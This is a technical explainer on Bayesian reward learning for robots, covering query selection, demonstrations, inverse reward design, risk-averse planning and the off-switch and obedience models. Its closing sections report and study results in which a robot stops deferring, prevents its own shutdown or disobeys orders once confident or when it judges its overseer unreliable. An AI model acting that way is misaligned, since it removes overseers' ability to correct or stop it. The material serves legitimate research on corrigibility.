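Bıyık and colleagues instead measure how much an answer should reduce the robot's uncertainty about w. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is −Σ p log₂ p and has units of bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The expected information gain from an answer q is

H(w) − E[H(w | q)] = E[log₂ P(w | q) − log₂ P(w)]

By Bayes' rule, P(w | q) / P(w) equals P(q | w) / P(q). Substituting this gives

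information gain = H(q) − E[H(q | w)]

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty, averaged over the possible values of w. So a good question has an answer that the person knows but the robot can't predict.

For paths A and B, the robot's uncertainty about the person's answer is 1 bit. If w = 0 or w = 2, the person chooses the better path with probability 0.881, which leaves 0.527 bits of uncertainty. If w = 1, the person chooses each path with probability 0.5, which leaves 1 bit. The average over the three values of w is 0.68 bits, so the information gain is 0.32 bits. The table compares this question with three others. Its last column shows the average volume removed, 1 − P(first)² − P(second)².

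| Question | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain | Volume removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Path A or path B | 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| Path A or an identical path | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 6 paved steps or 8 paved steps | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 12 paved steps, or 8 steps with 4 grass cells | 1 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.5 |

The third question is easy to answer, but the robot learns nothing about w from it because everyone prefers the shorter path. The fourth doubles the difference between A and B, which makes the answer clearer for anyone with w = 0 or w = 2. This question ranks first by information gain, but volume removal gives it the same score as the question with identical paths.

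The two scores take about the same time to compute. Bıyık and colleagues compared them in four simulated tasks, including driving, throwing an object into a basket and reaching with a robot arm. They generated 100 random rewards and used each score to choose from the same 500,000 questions. They learned the rewards faster with information gain in every task. The simulated people also made fewer mistakes on the questions chosen this way, especially the early ones.

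The researchers then asked 15 people about the driving and throwing tasks and 12 people about a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. In driving and throwing, they also reported significantly fewer pairs that they couldn't tell apart, and preferred the final behaviour learned from the information-gain questions. But the score can only identify easy questions if the choice model is accurate. If β is too high, the model will overestimate how well people can tell two options apart.

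The same score works with other posteriors. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026) uses it to choose which vibration patterns a user should compare. Its Gaussian process gives the reward difference a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. If h(p) is the entropy of an answer with probability p, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the comparison, the information gain is

h(Φ(m / √(v + σ²))) − E[h(Φ(d / σ))], where d is normal with mean m and variance v

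The score has to use a fixed σ, because the robot doesn't know in advance how confident the user will be.

Some systems aim to find good behaviour rather than learn the whole reward. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) combines two ways of choosing a rival to compare with a language model's answer. One favours other strong answers, and the other favours the rival whose chance of winning has the highest variance under the posterior. In the park, this variance is 0.097 for A against B and 0 for identical paths, so the second method also avoids the flaw in volume removal.

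### "About equal" and when to stop

People who can't see a difference may prefer to say so. Bıyık and colleagues add an "about equal" answer with a threshold δ:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

P(B) has the same form as P(A), with the paths swapped. At δ = 0, the model reduces to the usual Boltzmann likelihood. At δ = 1, someone with w = 1 says that paths A and B are about equal with probability 0.462, while someone with w = 0 or w = 2 does so with probability 0.222. The answer "about equal" would raise the probability of w = 1 from 0.333 to 0.511. Adding this option raises the question's expected information gain from 0.32 to 0.39 bits.

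The option also partly repairs volume removal, because the three answers to a question about identical paths are no longer equally likely. In the simulations, it improved volume removal considerably, but learning was still faster with information gain.

Bıyık and colleagues decide when the robot should stop asking by subtracting a penalty from each question's information gain. The robot stops when the result is negative for every question. Suppose the only available question is whether the person prefers path A or path B, and the penalty for asking it is 0.25 bits. The question is worth asking the first time because it yields 0.32 bits. After either answer, asking again would yield only 0.20 bits, so the robot stops. In practice, a designer has to decide how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth.

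Bıyık and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal, but their proof assumes that an earlier answer can't make a later question more valuable. This holds on average for a fixed list of questions, but it can fail when the robot chooses each question after hearing the last answer. Suppose a person strongly likes or strongly dislikes either grass or flowers, and the robot assigns equal probability to all four possibilities.

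- A question about grass gets a reliable answer if the person cares about grass and a coin toss otherwise, so it yields 0.5 bits. The same is true of flowers.
- Another question identifies the terrain they care about with 85% reliability and yields 0.39 bits.

If each question carries a penalty of 0.55 bits, the rule stops immediately. But the robot could ask one question to identify the terrain and a second about that terrain. The first would yield 0.39 bits and the second 0.85, for a total of 1.24 bits against a total penalty of 1.10. The rule can therefore stop too early, although it came close to the best possible result in the simulations.

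Choosing questions one at a time has the same weakness. The 2019 paper by Bıyık and colleagues includes a proof that doing so with information gain comes close to the best possible sequence, but *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges that information gain has no such guarantee. Volume removal has one, but it applies only to the unnormalized volume, so it is weak evidence of how well the robot learns.

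### Starting with a demonstration

Each answer to a comparison of two trajectories provides at most 1 bit of information. A demonstration can provide much more, so a robot can start with one and then use comparisons to refine its estimate of the reward function.

Suppose the person in the park first walks along path A when paths A, B and C are available. The posterior probabilities for w = 0, 1 and 2 are then 0.047, 0.312 and 0.641, as we saw earlier. We could next ask one of two questions about a larger park.

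| Question | Information gain before the demonstration | Information gain after the demonstration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 paved steps, or 8 steps with 4 grass cells | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| 14 paved steps, or 8 steps with 4 grass cells | 0.56 | 0.47 |

The demonstration has nearly ruled out w = 0, so the robot now needs to distinguish w = 1 from w = 2. The second question does this better, because a person with w = 1 would usually take the grassy path and a person with w = 2 would usually take the paved one. If the robot had asked before the demonstration, it would have chosen the first question.

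Bıyık and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that demonstrations should come before questions. The person gives the same demonstration either way, but the robot can use it only to choose questions that come afterwards. The argument is sound for a single question. For a longer sequence, it also requires that the questions the robot chooses one at a time form a good sequence, which isn't guaranteed. In simulations, putting the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better.

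Having at least one demonstration made a larger difference. In a driving task, a robot with one demonstration and 10 comparisons learned as much as a robot with 30 comparisons and no demonstration. Matching the robot that had a demonstration took 35 comparisons in a spacecraft landing task and 20 in an arm-reaching task. In the arm task, three demonstrations were worse than one, which Bıyık and colleagues attribute to poor demonstrations that concentrated the prior on the wrong rewards.

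Their formula for the prior may also contribute to the problem:

prior after demonstrations ∝ exp(β w·Σφ(ξ)) × original prior

This leaves out the likelihood's denominator, so the robot would learn nothing from a demonstration of path A, as we saw earlier. Bıyık and colleagues set β to 0.02 for demonstrations in most of their experiments, which limits the effect of this error but also makes the robot learn less from each demonstration.

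They also asked 15 people to train a real robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle. Each person trained it once with five demonstrations and Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. People significantly preferred the second system and thought its robot did the task better. Many robots trained only on demonstrations never tried to reach the goal, because they had learned to avoid the obstacle too strongly. However, people didn't find the second system easier to use. It used volume removal and took about 45 seconds to generate each question.

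### Correcting what demonstrations taught badly

A person demonstrating a task may focus on some features and neglect others. For example, someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup away from a laptop but not notice how close it gets to a person. The robot may then infer with high confidence that the distance to the person doesn't matter, and waste its first few questions correcting this mistake.

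In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) change the prior before the robot asks anything. They use a normal distribution to approximate the posterior after the demonstrations, and they divide the features into three groups.

- **Well taught:** the robot keeps the mean and covariance it learned.
- **Badly taught:** the robot makes the prior flat, so the demonstrations no longer affect these weights.
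- **Irrelevant:** the robot concentrates the weights near zero, more strongly when a language model is more confident that the feature doesn't matter.

An existing method uses the variation in the demonstrations to detect which features were taught badly. The flat prior leaves the most uncertainty about these features, so choosing questions by information gain favours questions about them without further changes.

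The robot can also tell the person what to focus on, for example the distance to the laptop. To interpret the answer, Merker and colleagues give each feature its own rationality coefficient βᵢ, which is 0 for every feature the robot asked the person to ignore. The likelihood of a trajectory is proportional to exp(Σ βᵢwᵢφᵢ).

In two simulated scenes, a robot arm carried a utensil or a coffee cup, and one or two features had been badly taught. With the flattened prior, the robot's chosen trajectories scored on average 13.0% better than with the standard method after 5 questions and 11.3% better after 10. The largest gain was 30.8%, after 4 questions in the utensil scene. Replacing the posterior with a normal distribution without changing the prior made results worse, so the improvement came from changing the prior for particular features.

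The explanations worked less consistently. When only one feature was badly taught, they helped at first, but performance declined as the robot asked more questions. Answers about a single feature don't reveal how to balance it against the others. Merker and colleagues suggest gradually widening the person's focus, but they haven't tested this.

In a study with 12 people, both the flattened prior and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward after 10 questions, and they worked best together. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer, reducing average workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. Still, people didn't significantly prefer having them, and some disliked concentrating on one feature.

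The study was easier than real use in two ways. The researchers told people what the robot should prioritize, so the answers didn't depend on personal preferences. They also gave the robot the correct list of badly taught features. In the simulations, the robot had to detect these features itself, and it performed worse at first when it discarded a correctly learned weight.

### Choosing among proxy rewards

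In inverse reward design, we normally observe only the proxy reward that a designer chose, which mainly shows what she considers the best behaviour in the training environment. Suppose Alice's park also has a paved path of 4 steps. This path is best for every w we have considered, so a proxy that leads to it gives us no information about how much she minds the grass.

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, solve this by asking the designer to choose from a small set of proxies. For example, the robot could offer Alice these two:

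- plus the steps, minus 3 times the grass cells, which leads to path A
- minus the steps, plus 3 times the grass cells, which leads to path B

Neither expresses what she wants, but her choice shows which of the two paths she prefers. It yields the same 0.32 bits as a direct comparison of A and B.

Offering a short list also removes two difficulties with plain inverse reward design. The learner generates the list, so it has the full set of proxies Alice could have chosen. The likelihood's denominator sums over only those few proxies, so the learner can calculate it exactly.

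To build a list, the learner starts with a random proxy, then repeatedly adds the one that most increases the expected information gain. With 100 proxies, there are about 75 million possible lists of five, but the learner scores only about 400 lists this way. The learner plans with all 100 proxies in advance, so it doesn't need to plan again while Alice is answering.

In a second kind of question, Alice sets the weights of one or a few features, perhaps with sliders, and the learner fixes the rest. The learner chooses which features she sets and the values of the fixed weights to make her answer as informative as possible. This choice takes up to a few seconds per question.

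Mindermann and colleagues tested these methods on choosing flights and on finding a route through a grid of hot and cold objects. Each task had 20 features and one training environment, and regret was measured in 100 new environments. Even randomly chosen short lists led to lower regret than plain inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Plain inverse reward design did better on the first question, because choosing from every proxy reveals more at once, but later questions added little. Actively choosing the lists improved the results further, and the step-by-step method did as well as picking the best of 10,000 random lists.

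The learner could also infer a true reward that depended on combinations of features, even though its queries included only linear proxies. When it wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, its uncertainty became very low but its regret was still high.

All the answers in these tests came from simulated designers who followed the assumed likelihood, with the correct β. Mindermann and colleagues also assumed that longer lists don't lead to more mistakes. As with plain inverse reward design, the answers provide no information about features missing from the training environment.

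### Guarantees for active demonstrations

A robot can also choose where a demonstration should begin. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes two ways to do this. One maximizes the information gain about the reward, and the other, PAC-EIG, maximizes the information gain about where the robot's policy makes mistakes. If the robot knows that w is either 2 or 5, it will take path A in both cases, so learning which value is right gains nothing under PAC-EIG.

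PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's expected return is within ε of the best possible. For each state and each alternative action, PAC-EIG records whether the robot's own action is at least as good, slightly worse, or much worse (by at least (1 − γ)ε, where γ is the discount factor).

The guarantee rests on a simple argument. If no policy meets the PAC condition, the robot's policy must have a reasonable chance of being much worse than the best action in some state. The expert would act differently there depending on whether the policy is right, so a demonstration provides at least a minimum amount of information. The robot's initial uncertainty is finite, so it must eventually meet the condition. For |S| states and |A| actions, the expected number of demonstrations is at most

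4h|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S| / (δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²)

where h is the largest possible initial uncertainty about the robot's mistakes.

This bound is far too loose for planning how many demonstrations to collect. For a park with 20 cells and 4 actions, with β = 1, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, it is about 10 billion. In an experiment on a 100-cell grid, a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the condition with ε = δ = 0.1 within 50 queries. Each query revealed one expert action. The proof covers the unweighted version, which did about as well as two other methods in that experiment.

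The proof also assumes finitely many states and actions, a robot that knows all the transition probabilities, and an expert who follows the action-level Boltzmann likelihood with a known β. It doesn't cover comparisons or an expert whose mistakes follow a different pattern.

The experiments also show that the flaw in volume removal can affect which demonstrations are requested. An earlier method requests demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. One test grid had a "jail" cell that the agent could never leave, so every action there was equally good and the expert chose at random. The earlier method selected this cell every time and gained no useful information. Both information-gain methods found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs.

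## Planning with the posterior

A robot with a posterior over reward functions still has to pick one path. Suppose it picks the path with the highest expected reward. For a linear reward,

E[w·φ(ξ)] = E[w]·φ(ξ)

so each trajectory has the same expected reward as it would if the robot were certain of the average weights. In the park, after one choice of path A, w = 0, 1 and 2 have posterior probabilities of 0.079, 0.333 and 0.587, and the average w is 1.51. Path B has an expected reward of −4 − 2 × 1.51 = −7.02 and path A has −6, so the robot takes path A. A robot that was certain that w = 1.51 would do the same. The equivalence also holds for neural network rewards, as long as the robot averages the networks' outputs and not their weights.

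Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that maximises expected reward under the posterior ignores the uncertainty that inverse reward design (IRD) computes. Uncertainty changes the robot's behaviour only if the robot is risk-averse or can learn more before committing to a plan.

### A shortcut over lava

Suppose the robot moves to a park with lava, which Alice's training park didn't have. A detour on pavement takes 6 steps, and a shortcut takes 4 but crosses one cell of lava. Alice's proxy gives no evidence about lava, so the posterior for lava's reward is the same as the prior, which gives +5, 0 and −5 equal probability.

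| Reward for crossing the lava | Reward of detour | Reward of shortcut | Advantage of shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +5 | −6 | 1 | 7 |
| 0 | −6 | −4 | 2 |
| −5 | −6 | −9 | −3 |

Crossing the lava has an average advantage of 2 over the detour, so a robot that maximizes expected reward crosses it. A robot that plans for the worst case, where the advantage is −3, takes the detour.

We can also mix the two rules by scoring the shortcut as λ times its average advantage, which is 2, plus (1 − λ) times its average advantage over the worst third of cases, which is −3. The second average is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). The score is 2λ − 3(1 − λ) = 5λ − 3, so the robot takes the shortcut only if λ is above 0.6. A robot that uses CVaR alone takes the detour unless it averages over more than about the worst 71% of cases.

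If crossing the lava is really worth +5, the cautious robot gives up 7 units of reward by taking the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids unfamiliar things because they might be lava will also avoid a giant pot of gold.

### The worst case over a path or at each step

To plan for the worst case, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a set of weights w₁, w₂ and so on from the posterior. One version of their planner finds the worst sample for each complete trajectory:

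choose ξ to maximize min over i of wᵢ·φ(ξ)

The other finds the worst sample separately for every state along the way:

choose ξ to maximize Σ (min over i of wᵢ·φ(s))

Suppose a path crosses two unfamiliar tiles. One sample assigns them rewards of −5 and +5, and the other assigns +5 and −5. The path totals 0 under both samples, so its worst-case total is 0. If the robot instead takes the worst case at each step, it scores the path at −10, which is lower than the total under either sample.

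The second version worked much better in preliminary tests, although it sounds unreasonable. "Inverse Reward Design" suggests that this is because the robot has only a limited number of samples. Suppose three unfamiliar terrains are each harmful with probability 1/3, independently, and the robot draws 10 samples. There is a 95% chance that every terrain is harmful in at least one sample, but only a 31% chance that all three are harmful in the same sample. A robot that evaluates whole trajectories needs such a sample to recognize how bad a path across all three could be.

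The second version is also easier to compute. Each state gets one fixed, pessimistic reward, so an ordinary planner can find the best path. When the robot evaluates whole trajectories, the reward for a step depends on the rest of the path, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use linear programming instead.

Both versions make the robot more cautious as it draws more samples, unless the prior limits how bad a reward can be. If the reward for lava has a standard normal distribution, the worst of 10 samples averages −1.54 and the worst of 1,000 averages −3.24. CVaR doesn't have this problem. The worst 5% of a standard normal distribution averages −2.06, and more samples only make the estimate more precise.

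### What the robot compares each reward with

Worst-case planning also depends on which feature values count as zero. In the table above, the detour crosses 0 lava cells and the shortcut crosses 1. Suppose an engineer instead counts lava relative to the shortcut, so that the shortcut has a count of 0 and the detour −1. The shortcut now has a reward of −4 under all three candidates, and the detour has −11, −6 or −1. The shortcut's advantage over the detour is still 7, 2 or −3. But the worst case is now −4 for the shortcut and −11 for the detour, so the robot crosses the lava.

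Expected reward doesn't have this problem, because changing the zero changes the expected reward of every path by the same amount. The worst case can come from a different candidate for each path, so the shifts no longer cancel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fix this by subtracting a reference value cᵢ from each path's reward under sample wᵢ. They tried three references:

- the features of the initial state, which makes the robot tend to stay where it is when it is very uncertain
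- the average features that the proxy produced in the training environment, which makes the robot tend to repeat what it did there
- the logarithm of Σ exp(wᵢ·φ(ξ)) over all trajectories, which turns each score into the log-probability that a Boltzmann-rational agent with weights wᵢ would choose that path

The choice of reference can reverse the decision. If we treat the detour as familiar behaviour and measure the shortcut against it, the robot takes the detour. If we use the third reference, with these two paths as the only options, the worst score is −3.05 for the shortcut and −7.00 for the detour, so the robot takes the shortcut. Under this reference, missing a +5 counts as a loss, and that loss is larger than the one from crossing harmful lava.

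The second reference worked best in the preliminary tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this was because the training and test maps were similar enough that the robot could usually find a familiar kind of path. They expect the right choice of reference to depend on the situation. A designer who wants a cautious robot therefore has to decide what counts as playing safe, since the posterior doesn't determine it.

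### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD with this kind of planning in Lavaland, a set of grid maps with grass, dirt, target cells and lava. They generated the maps so that neighbouring cells tended to match. Apart from the targets, the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The experiment had four conditions.

- For side effects, the robot had one indicator feature per terrain, including lava, but the training map contained no lava.
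- For reward hacking, two sensors each reported grass, dirt or target, which gave six features. The sensors always agreed in training. In the test, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like a target to the other.
- For raw observations, each cell produced 50 numbers from a normal distribution that depended on its terrain. The researchers fitted the proxy by linear regression to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target cells, with rewards of −0.2, 0.1 and 1.
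- For classifier features, a program first used the 50 numbers to label each cell as grass, dirt or target. The proxy then gave the same three rewards to the labels.

In the first two conditions, the researchers picked the proxy at random. They compared a robot that took the proxy literally with robots that used IRD, using both approximations to the normalizing constant Z(w) described earlier. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

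IRD greatly reduced this share in the first two conditions. In the reward hacking condition, the robot went to targets that both sensors recognized, because rewards that relied on either sensor fitted the proxy equally well. The results with raw observations were similar, although the robot had no feature for lava. Many weightings of the 50 numbers produce the same behaviour on grass and dirt but give lava different rewards, and the planner avoided the cells where the rewards differed.

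All the methods did worse with classifier features. The classifier has no label for lava, so it is fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target, which attracts the literal robot. IRD also has a harder problem here because the proxy's behaviour comes from the labels, which aren't a linear function of the 50 numbers. The learner has to find a linear reward that reproduces this behaviour and also work out how uncertain that reward is. This condition is probably the most realistic of the four, since many robots classify what they see before they evaluate it.

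The measure favours cautious planning, because a robot that never moved would score perfectly. The researchers also chose the planning method using preliminary tests on the first two conditions, so the results for those conditions may slightly overstate its performance. No human designer wrote any of the proxies, so the experiment shows that the method can protect a robot from terrain missing in training, but not how well it handles the mistakes designers make.

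*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) adapted the idea to a simulated ground vehicle in a 3-D village. A person drove the vehicle almost entirely on asphalt, in an area without mud. The learner then computed a posterior over 64 reward functions, in which grass, mud and asphalt could each be worth −2, −1, 0 or 1. For each terrain, it used the average weight unless the entropy exceeded a threshold, in which case it used the lowest possible weight. This produces a single reward function before the vehicle sets out, so the vehicle doesn't have to plan with many at once.

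The table shows results on three test routes for a uniform prior and for maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which gives a single estimate. Each result is an average over five runs.

| Route | Time in mud, single estimate | Time in mud, Bayesian | Path length, single estimate | Path length, Bayesian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 31% | 21% | 327 | 336 |
| 2 | 17% | 0% | 267 | 436 |
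| 3 | 90% | 0% | 465 | 455 |

The Bayesian vehicle avoided the mud completely on two routes, although this made one of them 63% longer. These results came from mud's average weight of −0.687, not from risk aversion. The learner used the average because the entropy for mud was 0.981, below the threshold of 0.99. The single estimate left mud at its starting value of 0, which made it look better than grass. The Bayesian average was lower mainly because the allowed weights have an average of −0.5. With a lower threshold of 0.95, mud and grass would both have received −2, so the vehicle would have had no reason to prefer grass to mud.

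### Balancing the average and the worst cases

A robot vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern can afford more risk than a car that meets an unfamiliar object on the road. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, let the designer set this balance. Their method, BROIL, finds the policy that maximizes

λ × (average return) + (1 − λ) × CVaR

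where the average and the CVaR are both over the posterior. They specify the worst fraction through a number α, so α = 0.95 means the worst 5% of reward functions.

An alternative measure, value at risk, looks only at the outcome on the edge of the worst 5%. It doesn't change if the outcomes beyond this edge become a thousand times worse, and finding the policy that maximizes it is NP-hard. CVaR takes the whole tail into account and is easier to optimize because we can write it as

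CVaR = max over σ of (σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α))

Here X is the return and σ is a trial cut-off for the worst cases. For the shortcut over lava, X is 7, 2 or −3, and we set 1 − α = 1/3 to consider the worst third of cases. Setting σ = 2 gives 2 − 3 × 5/3 = −3, which is the correct return for that third. Setting σ = 7 gives 7 − 3 × 5 = −8, which is lower and so isn't the maximum.

The formula lets BROIL find the best policy with a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that standard software solves efficiently. The main unknowns are the occupancies u(s, a), the discounted number of times the robot expects to take action a in state s. If the learner has N sampled reward functions rᵢ with probabilities pᵢ, it maximizes

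λ Σ pᵢvᵢ + (1 − λ)(σ − Σ pᵢzᵢ / (1 − α))

subject to these conditions:

- vᵢ = Σ u(s, a) rᵢ(s, a), the policy's return under reward function i
- zᵢ ≥ σ − vᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0, so zᵢ measures how far the return falls below the cut-off
- Σ u(s, a) over the actions in s equals the chance of starting in s plus γ times the expected flow into s from other state-action pairs
- u(s, a) ≥ 0

The third condition ensures the robot can only leave a state as often as it arrives there. Dividing u(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability that the robot takes action a in that state. A laptop can solve problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds.

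The best policy may be random. Suppose there are two shortcuts, and each saves 2 steps but crosses one of the unfamiliar tiles. Under one sample, their advantages over the detour are −3 and 7, and under the other these values are swapped. A robot that commits to either shortcut has a worst case of −3. If it tosses a coin to choose between them, its expected advantage is 2 under both samples, so even a worst-case planner prefers the coin toss to the detour. Whichever sample is right, the robot will still take the harmful shortcut half the time, because CVaR over reward functions protects against wrong beliefs about the reward but not against bad luck in the toss.

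Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL on a factory machine with four stages of wear. At each stage, the factory can replace parts at a fairly predictable cost or do nothing, which is cheap on average but occasionally very expensive, especially for an old machine. With λ = 1, the policy never replaced parts. With λ = 0 and α = 0.99, it always replaced them at the last stage and sometimes at the second and third. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved the worst cases while slightly reducing average return.

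They also used a grid of white and red cells, with a single demonstration that passed only through white cells. The demonstration showed that the demonstrator preferred white to red, but not how bad red was. The results again depended on the reference point. When BROIL maximized the CVaR of its own return, it took a shortcut through a red cell even at λ = 0, because white cells might also carry a penalty and the shortcut crossed fewer of them. When it maximized the CVaR of its return minus the demonstrator's, it avoided red completely at λ = 0. The demonstrator never entered a red cell, so a policy that does will compare badly under any reward function that gives red a large penalty. Both versions beat two earlier methods, but Brown and colleagues measured this on rewards from the learner's own posterior, so the comparison doesn't test whether the posterior is right.

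### Larger problems

The linear program needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements. Their version improves a neural network policy by trial and error. In each round, the learner

1. runs the current policy and records some trajectories
2. computes the average return of these trajectories under every sampled reward function
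3. finds the cut-off σ by trying each of these returns in the CVaR formula
4. makes actions more likely if they did well, giving reward function i a weight of pᵢ(λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α)) if its return is at or below the cut-off and pᵢλ otherwise

With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.9, a reward function under which the policy does badly counts 11 times as much as an equally probable one under which it does well. The learner doesn't need extra trials because it can score the same trajectories under all the reward functions.

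In a navigation task, a patch of grey ground had a positive value on average but a 5% chance of being extremely harmful. Policies with a high λ cut across it, while those with a low λ went around it. At λ = 0, training was unstable, and the resulting policy had a worse average return and a worse CVaR than the policy for λ = 0.2.

Javed and colleagues then used posteriors from Bayesian REX, which infers the last layer of a reward network from ranked demonstrations. In the TrashBot task, a robot that learned from three comparisons had to collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border. In the Reacher task, an arm had to reach a target without entering a region that no demonstration had visited. The table compares policies trained on the maximum-likelihood reward, the posterior mean and the BROIL objective.

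| Task and measure | Maximum likelihood | Posterior mean | BROIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TrashBot, pieces collected | 2.6 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| TrashBot, steps in the border | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Reacher, steps in the unknown region | 28.4 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Reacher, steps at the target | 16.8 | 94.5 | 102.0 |

In TrashBot, planning cautiously made the robot collect more rubbish. The demonstrators had spent most of their time on white ground, so the posterior mean gave about as much reward for being there as for collecting rubbish. A robot could earn this reward by staying on white ground and doing little else. But many sampled reward functions gave white ground a negative weight, so the robot could do well under all the samples only by collecting rubbish. In the video game Boxing, the score is hits landed minus hits taken. BROIL scored 23.9, and no other method scored above 1.7. The other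 rewards encouraged the player to stay close and throw punches without regard for the opponent's punches.

These comparisons probably overstate the benefit. For TrashBot and Boxing, Javed and colleagues report the λ that worked best, which a designer without access to the true reward couldn't identify. The Reacher and Boxing results come from only three training runs per method. Cautious planning also depends on the tails of the posterior, which approximate methods can get wrong even when their averages are good, as QVIRL's results showed.

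A simpler form of caution shrinks uncertain rewards towards zero. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides an action's estimated value by 1 plus a multiple of its uncertainty. In a grid with tempting but harmful trap cells, this reduced visits to the traps by 93.6%. The evidence is weak because the simulated annotators were designed to disagree about the traps, so their disagreement marked the cells the agent had to avoid. The average true return also remained negative, at −4.0, in a task where reaching the goal earned 10. The formula also fails when values are negative, as they are in the park. A familiar path worth −6 keeps its score, but an unfamiliar path worth −8 can rise to −4, so the robot would then prefer the path it knows less about.

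### Asking before acting

The robot doesn't have to avoid the lava if it can ask Alice about it. If she always answers correctly, the robot will take the shortcut when its advantage is 7 or 2 and the detour otherwise, for an average advantage of (7 + 2 + 0)/3 = 3. Without asking, the best average is 2, so even a risk-neutral robot should be willing to spend up to 1 step getting the answer.

The most cautious robot, a pure worst-case planner, won't spend any steps on asking whether the lava is harmful. If it is, the robot ends up on the detour anyway and has wasted the steps it spent asking. With the mixed rule, the robot should spend up to 1.8 steps on asking at λ = 0.6, where it would otherwise be undecided, compared with 1 step at λ = 1 and none at λ = 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be important for using the IRD posterior well, and this example suggests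 that a robot that asks them needs to give some weight to the average as well as the worst case.

### Letting the person decide

The robot can also announce its plan and let the person stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study when a robot has a reason to allow this. The robot can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. Let U be the plan's value to the person, compared with 0 for being switched off. If the person always decides correctly, waiting gains the robot

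Δ = min(E[max(U, 0)], E[max(−U, 0)])

compared with its best alternative. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could have either sign. For the shortcut over lava, with the detour in place of being switched off, Δ is the smaller of 3 and 1. The gain of 1 is the same as the value of asking.

The usual argument that a robot can ignore uncertainty about its reward assumes that the robot can't learn more about it. With an off switch, the robot can learn more, because a person who reaches for the switch reveals that the plan is probably bad. This gives the robot a reason to wait for the person's decision. If that decision has nothing to do with U, the robot can't learn about U from it and should prevent the shutdown if the plan looks good.

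People make mistakes, so suppose the person approves a plan with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βU)). The table shows the robot's expected advantage if it proposes the shortcut. If it doesn't wait for approval, the best it can do is 2.

| Rationality coefficient β | Expected advantage of proposing the shortcut | What the robot does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infinite | 3.00 | Waits for approval |
| 1 | 2.87 | Waits for approval |
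| 0.1 | 1.50 | Takes the shortcut without waiting |

The robot stops deferring when β falls below about 0.22. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

Deference also depends on how uncertain the robot is. If the robot's belief about U is normal with mean μ and variance σ²,

Δ = σ² × E[slope of the approval probability] − |μ| × P(person overrides the robot's best guess)

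The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's approval responds strongly to U. The second is the robot's expected loss if overrides were random. As the variance shrinks, the first term disappears. For example, if the robot is certain that the lava is worth 0, the shortcut has an advantage of 2. A person with β = 1 would approve it with probability 0.881, so waiting is worth only 1.76, and the robot goes ahead without permission.

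A designer could keep the robot deferential by making it more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but this makes it less useful. In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty reduced this value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### How deference fades

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that receives an order in each round, updates its posterior and then decides whether to obey. In this simplified model, the robot's action in one round doesn't affect later rounds or what it learns. The best robot therefore plans with the posterior mean, and it does at least as well on average as one that always obeys.

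Suppose the person in the park has chosen path A twice and now orders the robot to take path B. With β = 1, the robot's average w is 1.35 after it counts the order as evidence. Path B has an expected reward of −6.70, so the robot disobeys and takes path A. This helps the person if the order was a mistake. But if the person has just noticed that path A is flooded, and the robot has no feature for flooding, the robot has mistaken a good order for a bad one.

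As the robot in this model learns more, it obeys less often, until it follows an order only when the order is the best one. Disobeying eventually brings a larger benefit for people who make more mistakes, although the robot learns from them more slowly. These results assume the robot's model of people is correct.

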